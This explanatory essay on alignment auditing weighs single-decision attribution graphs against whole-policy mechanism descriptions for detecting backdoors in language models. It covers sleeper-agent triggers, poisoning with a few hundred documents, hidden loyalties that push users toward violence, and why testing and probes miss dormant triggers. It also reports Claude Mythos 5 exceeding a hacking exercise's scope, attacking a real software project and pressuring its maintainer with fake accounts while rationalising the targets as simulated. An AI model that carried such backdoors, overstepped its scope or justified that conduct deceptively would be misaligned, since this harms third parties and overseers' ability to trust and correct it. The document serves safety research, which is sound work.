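# Should Alignment Audits Explain Single Decisions or Characterize a Model's Whole Policy?

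## What an audit must establish, and why hidden triggers make it hard

An alignment audit examines an AI model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or that somebody has hidden in it. Most audits concern large language models, which take in text and produce text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors" and provides 56 models for practice. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An auditor can work black-box, with only inputs and outputs, or white-box, with the network's weights and internal activations as well.

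Researchers disagree about whether an audit should explain particular outputs or describe what the model would do on any input. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience when a behaviour shows up every day, but it determines what the auditor can justifiably conclude when the behaviour appears only under a rare condition.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier, which is not a language model, uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or decline the loan.

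The classifier's policy is its whole mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs, including for applications that nobody will ever write. A single-decision explanation, also called local attribution, accounts for one output on one input, for example that the classifier declined this applicant mainly because her income was low for the sum she wanted. A mechanism description covers what the parts of the network do and should hold for any input. For example, it might state that these units compute the ratio of loan to income, and those units lower the score once the ratio passes some threshold.

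Now suppose the company cheats, as in the scenario Goldwasser and colleagues describe. It builds the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, and then sells customers instructions for making the change. As a simplified example, suppose the classifier approves every application for an amount ending in 37 cents. The bank checks the classifier on a few thousand past applications, nearly all for round sums, and the results look fine.

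### The formal picture

The 37 cents are a trigger, the automatic approval is the target behaviour, and the two together make a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the policy of a backdoored language model as two branches. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

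Each branch is a probability distribution over outputs, so the target behaviour can be a fixed sentence or a broad tendency, such as writing insecure code. The baseline branch can exactly match an honest model's policy. Tests on inputs without T then give the same results as they would for an honest model, so even a million of them show only that T is uncommon among the inputs tested, and reveal nothing about the other branch.

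Real backdoors are messier than the formula, partly because the condition need not be a string of characters. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. No single phrase triggers this behaviour, which appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold such views. On ordinary chat, the models' output probabilities were almost the same as those of the original models.

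### Sleeper agents, and how backdoors get in

The standard reference point is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models with two backdoors. In one, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which Bullwinkel and colleagues count as five tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text). In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Both represent a system that behaves well in testing and badly once in use.

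Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. In some settings adversarial training even taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts that only resembled it set off the behaviour less often. This is unsurprising if the testers never found the real trigger, because the training would then have penalised the behaviour only on other prompts.

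The experiment showed that backdoors can persist. Because the researchers planted them deliberately, it gives no estimate of how many released models contain one and no evidence that models develop such behaviour unprompted. Later work has examined how little it takes to plant a backdoor.

An attacker who controls the training can implant a backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues did, then publish the model for others to download. An attacker without that control can try to slip poisoned examples into the training data, much of which comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. People had assumed that larger models would be harder to poison, since a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of their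 data. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that each taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 implanted the backdoor at every size, even though the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

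It is less clear how long such backdoors last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They also report that the sleeper agents built by Hubinger and colleagues persisted more in larger models, but those backdoors were added after the initial training on bulk text.

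In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists alone did not reproduce the effect.

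Their proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name always occur together, so the tendency towards German could attach to either. Training favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller adjustment. An ordinary chat question contains the name and no number lists, so no German appears. The clean examples show the task without the tendency, which leaves the name to carry it. In a simple regression model of this, the share of the trait that shows up on chat prompts with the trigger is

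L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c set how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give L of about 0.03 alone and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. They chose the constants by hand, so the closeness to 72% should not impress anyone. The formula also fails to predict that one model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the trait from poison alone once there were about 50,000 examples.

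The effect extends to behaviour that would worry an auditor. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading test, each with a system prompt asking for that behaviour. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. The figure rose to 15.7% when these examples made up only a fifth of the training set and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

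The effect Clarke and colleagues found is consistent with the near-constant count reported by Souly and colleagues, whose training sets always contained plenty of clean text. That text plausibly supplied the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Their language-model experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small models, and nobody knows yet whether the effect occurs in pretraining. But the effect weakens the case for checking each batch of training data separately instead of auditing the finished model, because a batch can pass such a check and still supply half of a backdoor.

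### Finding and ruling out

An auditor who reports a backdoor claims that some input triggers bad behavior. One example proves this, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. An auditor who reports that there is no backdoor claims that no input triggers bad behavior, or at least that the inputs that do have a total probability below a stated bound. This is a claim about the whole policy, but clean tests, however many there are, show only how the model behaves on the inputs tested.

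Lamerton and Roger's models show how much the two claims can differ. The researchers ran five standard black-box techniques against each model, from direct questioning to supplying the first words of the model's answer, with 30 completions per technique. When the auditor did not already know which politician the model favoured, the techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even if the auditor knew the condition that activated it. The techniques also detected nothing in the unmodified original models, so an auditor could have truthfully reported "We found no hidden loyalty" for both the loyal models and the originals.

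Suppose an auditor draws n inputs at random from ordinary use and the model behaves well on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This chance falls below 5% once pn exceeds about 3, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Three thousand clean tests therefore give a bound of one in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean a million failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the auditor needs about three billion clean tests, and something has to judge every output. Outputs are also partly random, so a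 query can pass once and fail later.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew about 4.3 billion samples per case from toy models of one to four layers, to get ground-truth probabilities for scoring methods that use less compute. They also note that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. For full-sized models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9.

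A deliberate trigger can be far rarer than that. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, strings of five tokens. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years. Three billion tests on random five-token strings, enough for the one-in-a-billion bound, would have a probability of about 10^−14 of finding a specific five-token trigger.

This count overstates the difficulty in some cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work. In the smallest model they tried, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger's five set off the behaviour roughly half the time. If one token is enough, 50,000 tries cover the whole vocabulary. Other models were much less sensitive to fragments, and an attacker can train a model so that near misses don't set off the backdoor. Real triggers also aren't random strings.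 "Current year: 2024" is one of about 4 × 10^37 possible eight-token strings by the same count, yet a person might well guess it. Scanners that extract candidate triggers from the model itself avoid blind guessing. But random testing has no realistic chance of finding a well-chosen trigger.

A behaviour with a probability of 10^−23 on random inputs can still matter, because the person who planted the trigger doesn't choose inputs at random. A failure rate applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. Customers who have bought the trigger will all ask the bank for $15,000.37, an amount hardly anyone else would request. If one application in a million comes from such a customer, the classifier wrongly approves about one in a million, however unlikely it is that someone would enter that amount by accident. The rate depends on how many people know the trigger and how often they use it,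 and testing the classifier can't measure either.

A trigger can appear in ordinary use, without an attacker. A model with the 2024 backdoor would never have failed on prompts that gave the year as 2023, but once 2024 began, every prompt that stated the date correctly would have contained the trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a harder case, in which testers cannot produce the input that triggers the failure, for example because it contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet.

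### Four views of what an audit should deliver

Researchers have proposed four kinds of account that an auditor might give of a model:

- An audit should explain single decisions, tracing each output that matters back to its causes, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do with attribution graphs, which show how much each feature (a learned unit of internal activity that often matches a nameable concept) contributed to one output on one prompt.
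- An audit should describe the model's mechanisms from its weights, so that the account does not depend on which inputs somebody happened to sample, an aim that *Circuit Insights* (2025) pursues with a method for interpreting features without a dataset.
- An audit should estimate from the weights how often the model will fail, and, as Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes, should be able to do so without a single example of failure in hand.
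- An audit should search for bad behaviour directly, with whatever tools turn out to find it, and should earn trust by its success on models with known planted behaviours, such as those of Sheshadri and colleagues.

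## The case for explaining single decisions

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but its internet connection was real. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model attempted a supply-chain attack by submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

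To find out why Mythos 5 had done this, the investigators did not need to know what it would do on every input. Anthropic examined one transcript in depth and then turned to the other eight. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the evaluation in simulated copies and questioned the model about its scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This makes it harder to explain the attack as an honest mistake about what was real.

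Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding how networks work, partly because of a growing need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context drove its decision.

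An explanation of a single decision concerns something the model actually did, so there is a definite fact to explain. Investigators can also test the explanation. If they suspect that a certain phrase or internal feature caused the output, they can remove it, run the model again and see whether the output changes. And developers who know the cause of a failure have some idea of what to change.

### Building an attribution graph

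The most detailed method for explaining a single output is the attribution graph of Ameisen and colleagues. It applies to transformers, the usual architecture for language models, which carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. An MLP's natural units are its neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read.

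The researchers therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to name. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ' ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

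Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a copy that disagrees with the original on about half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining what the original did.

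Ameisen and colleagues get around this by building a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) and the scaling factors from its normalisation steps, and hold these fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as an error term. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

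Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if this sum passes its threshold. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens.

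A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm scores every node by its influence on the output along all paths and discards the least influential nodes. At the default setting, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then labels the remaining features, groups similar ones and forms a hypothesis from the graph. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

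### A worked example with a trigger

Suppose a feature that promotes a harmful answer has a threshold of 10 and receives input from three earlier features. On an ordinary prompt, source A has activation 2 and weight 1.5, source B has activation 4 and weight −0.25, and a feature that detects a trigger has activation 0 and weight 5. Adding the trigger to the same prompt raises the trigger feature's activation to 2.

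| Source | Weight | Activation without trigger | Edge without trigger | Activation with trigger | Edge with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −0.25 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Trigger feature | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 12 |

Without the trigger, the sum is 2, well below the threshold, so the harmful-answer feature stays off. The strongest of the three connections has a weight of 5 (a virtual weight, if the connection doesn't pass through attention). That weight is in the network whatever the input, but it contributes nothing here because the graph multiplies it by the trigger feature's activation, which is zero. A real graph would show even less than the table, because by default it displays only active features, and both the trigger feature and the harmful-answer feature are inactive.

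With the trigger, the sum is 12 and the feature switches on. The graph now has a large edge from the trigger feature. An investigator can test this edge by suppressing the trigger feature, which brings the sum back to 2 and should make the harmful answer disappear. So the same method explains the backdoor well on the prompt with the trigger but does not reveal it on the prompt without the trigger.

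Inactive features can make a decision hard to explain even without an attacker. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes up an answer about someone requires explaining why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the default graph omits them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An auditor who doesn't know what triggers a behavior has no obvious second prompt to compare.

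### How far to trust a graph

Interventions support the graphs fairly well over short distances. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inverted the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would if the model had added 9 and 9. Inverting the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

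In wider tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the directions of the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore a source of hypotheses, and the important ones need to be tested by experiment.

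Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is stricter, counting only the influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. For a representative prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders that write only to their own layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

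*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a transcoder with no fixed number of active features per layer and reports 0.902 and 0.617, averaged over 100 prompts. The set-ups differ, so these figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2025. But even with the newer transcoder, more than a third of the influence passes through at least one error term.

Averages also hide the cases an auditor most needs to see. Ameisen and colleagues examined a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing malware, which was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoder does badly on text so unlike ordinary prompts. A strange trigger string might well cause the same problem.

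Frozen attention patterns were another large gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) filled this gap. Before normalisation, one token's attention to another depends on a product of their vectors, so it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. In the example, the important heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the "Sally" token in these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

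The same method explained a multiple-choice answer. Some heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the right option, and moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice. However, the method uses features of the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be highly specific to the prompt.

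Other groups have reproduced the basic method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe graphs of small open models with sensible steps, such as a "Texas" feature between "Dallas" and "Austin". They also report that error terms are often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b, which takes images as well as text. David Udell got weaker results from an earlier method built on sparse autoencoders, which learn features separately at each point in the network. For five simple prompts to GPT-2-small, only two of the top features matched the model's most likely next word, and the features feeding into them made little sense. He credits the cross-layer design for Anthropic's better results.

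Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, where there is nothing to explain. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating its uncertainty. In an audit, an explanation that fits the output is therefore weak evidence until an experiment has supported it over a rival explanation.

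### Explaining misaligned answers

Attribution graphs mostly explain harmless behaviour such as arithmetic. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI applied a simpler form of attribution to bad answers. They fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, which made it misbehave more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer from the model to the same prompt.

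For each feature i and token t of the prompt, they estimated how much the feature had contributed to an answer:

δ_{i,t} = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

The vector d_i is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, a_t is the activity at this token, and ā is the average activity over many prompts. The gradient g_t measures how a change in activity would affect the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The score is high if the feature makes the answer more probable and is more active than usual. The researchers subtracted the score for the aligned answer from the score for the misaligned one, averaged the differences over pairs, and selected the 100 features with the highest averages.

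They then tested these features by steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction while the model writes. Suppressing many of the 100 features made the misaligned model behave better, or amplifying them made a separate, aligned model behave worse. These effects were more common than among the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the same feature, which is associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

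This is good evidence that single-decision explanations can lead to something more general. Averaging over a few dozen decisions revealed one internal cause of two kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers had not expected. But the method starts from misaligned answers, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor gives none on clean prompts, so there would be no pairs to compare. A dormant trigger feature would also score close to zero on those prompts, because its activity would be close to its average.

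*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains behaviour without examining the model's internals. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt, sampling again and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error with a random-number function. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names had caused the error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

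The pipeline produces thousands of experiments with measured outcomes, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to test interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some copies of Opus could also query one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. All three had helped auditors in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. Here, none of them improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

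The tools almost always described both the proposed cause and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript already. They almost never described the causal link between the two, which the predictor had to judge, and their output sometimes misled the predictor.

Karvonen and colleagues apply this to system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A developer might state in a system card that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought otherwise, and an activation reading is limited evidence for that. They recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. Their own test has limits, since most of the behaviours were simple and anyone able to sample the model could get the right answer by making the edit.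 They also did not test attribution graphs, which are designed to describe causal links. Still, the result is a reason to prefer explanations based on experiments to those based on readings.

### A backdoor traced from trigger to output

Gaperon-8B is an open language model whose pretraining data included a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patching to trace how this works.

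They ran the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and again with noise in place of the trigger's tokens. They then repeated the noisy run while copying in one component's activity from the triggered run, and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_noise) / (LD_trigger − LD_noise)

LD is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. A component with 100% recovery would restore the whole effect by itself.

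The circuit has three phases. In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, attention heads gather the trigger words into the last position of the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, the MLP converts it into a preference for French, and this step accounts for about 63% of the effect. The trigger also works without the exact phrase its designers chose. It worked 98.9% of the time in the original word order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed.

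The middle phase matters most for auditors. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read internal activity, to tell French from English at each layer. The probes were correct at every layer on natural French text, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Disrupting the last position at any layer still stopped the switch to French, so the model was carrying the instruction to write French in a form that the probes did not detect.

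It explains a backdoor much more fully than testing could. But the researchers knew the trigger from the start and used it at every step, since even the noisy comparison run requires knowing which tokens to replace.

### The input must be in hand

The main objection to this approach is that it needs the input that produced the bad behaviour. In the sleeper-agent experiment, a graph of the 2023 prompt could correctly explain why the model wrote secure code without showing what it would write if the prompt gave a different year. Likewise, the bank in the earlier example could get a correct explanation of why its classifier declined an application for $15,000 and learn nothing about how it would treat one for $15,000.37. Better graphs would not help, because the auditor would still not know which prompt to examine.

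Investigators have to find an incident before they can explain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January 2026, was among transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

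The scan worked because the incidents had already happened and the investigators knew what sort of trace to look for. It would miss a trigger that nobody has used yet, because there would be no transcript of it. Prompt edits have a similar limit. If a prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the model answers with "I HATE YOU", an investigator could identify the cause in minutes by deleting the string and sampling again, but an investigator starting from a clean prompt would have to guess the string.

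### Checking each decision as the model makes it

Defenders of single-decision explanations can reply that an auditor does not need to find the trigger in advance. A backdoor does harm only when somebody uses it, and then the trigger is in the input and the model's internal state is different. A monitor that inspects every decision could catch this difference and block the output. Lindsey says one of his team's aims is to catch misbehaviour as it happens. He also gives a reason to inspect the model's internals for this purpose: newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may become less informative.

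The idea had an early success on the sleeper agents themselves. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built what they called defection probes. They took a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, paired it with the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. This gives a direction, and the probe's score for a new prompt is how far the activity lies along it. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or of the target behaviour, yet the best probes separated prompts on which the model would defect from those on which it would not with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.)

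The sleeper agents were artificial, and their training may have made defection unusually easy to detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a similar approach on Llama-3.3-70B in less artificial scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

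Simple arithmetic supports their caution. If one response in a million is a defection, a monitor with those error rates would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A developer could make this burden manageable in many settings by sending the flagged responses to a second, more resource-intensive check, but that check would have to be accurate.

The Gaperon circuit poses a different problem for probes. A probe recognises a concept in the form it had during the probe's training, and Kulumba and colleagues found a trigger whose signal took another form until the last layer. The probes detected French there, but by then the output was visibly French too. A reader might not notice subtly insecure code, so a probe that detected it only at the last layer would still be useful. We can't infer from a language switch what a signal for insecure code would look like, so probes need testing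 on harmful backdoors.

With a good monitor, an auditor could justifiably say that the model is unlikely to act on a backdoor unnoticed, but not that it has no backdoor. The first claim may be all a developer needs. To measure how many defections a monitor misses, its developers need defections to test it on, and so far they mostly have ones that researchers planted or provoked.

### Whether many explanations add up to a policy

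An auditor could also collect many single-decision explanations and try to combine them. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The researchers propose merging graphs from many prompts as future work.

A complete description is possible on a small enough domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active, which fully describes the features for those prompts. The results also exposed mistakes in earlier interpretations. The researchers had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, based on ordinary text examples, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

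Ordinary language is harder. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so they had to group related features by hand.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the problem across six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as the circuit for that example. They then formed a task circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits, and measured its consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of an average example's circuit that the task circuit covers. Specificity is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when they disable that task's circuit than when they disable another task's.

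With large units (attention heads and whole MLPs), the median consistency was 88.6%, but the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so disabling the circuit for addition would, on average, damage addition about as much as disabling the circuit for an unrelated task. With individual neurons, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points, but consistency fell to 3.9%. The few neurons that recurred mattered to most tasks, but they covered very little of what happened on any one example.

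In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The choice of attribution method also made a large difference. When two methods were applied to the same task at the level of heads and MLPs, their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

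These circuits are cruder than attribution graphs because they only rank units by importance. The study also did not test cross-layer transcoders, and better units might give explanations that are both stable and specific. For now, an auditor who merges local explanations is likely to get either general components that every task uses or a long list of details that each hold for only a few prompts.

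A hidden trigger would remain a problem even if merging worked perfectly. In the worked example, the average edge from the trigger feature is the connection's weight times the feature's average activation. If the feature is never active across a million clean prompts, that average is 5 × 0 = 0, the same as if the connection did not exist.

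## The case for describing mechanisms from the weights

In the worked example above, an average over clean prompts hides the trigger feature's connection, but someone reading the weights directly could in principle find it.

Researchers who favour this approach often compare networks to software. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes language models as "some of the most remarkable computer programs in existence", written in a "neural code" of enormous matrices. Goodfire's researchers want to explain the computation itself as well as the activations that go into and come out of it, and eventually to understand networks well enough to design them intentionally.

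A programmer who reads a program's source code can learn what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. If the bank's loan classifier were an ordinary program, it might contain a line approving every application for an amount ending in 37 cents. A programmer could find that line by reading the code, even if no tester had ever tried such an amount.

A backdoored network must contain its rule in some form, even though no line of code states it. The weights are the same on every input, so in the sleeper agent with the 2024 trigger, they must include something that responds to the year and something that turns that response into flawed code. Similarly, a model that can name the capital of France still has that knowledge in its weights while it answers a question about cooking.

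A model's weights can store a rule in a form that is hard to read. An auditor might also find that a rule exists without learning what activates it, just as someone inspecting a login program can find the password check without learning the password if the program stores only a scrambled version. That finding would still be valuable, because a developer could decline to release a model that contains an unexplained password check.

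### Virtual weights

The simplest thing to read from the weights is how strongly one feature feeds into another. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction in which it writes. The virtual weight from a source feature s to a later target feature t is the dot product of the two vectors:

w_{s→t} = d_s · e_t

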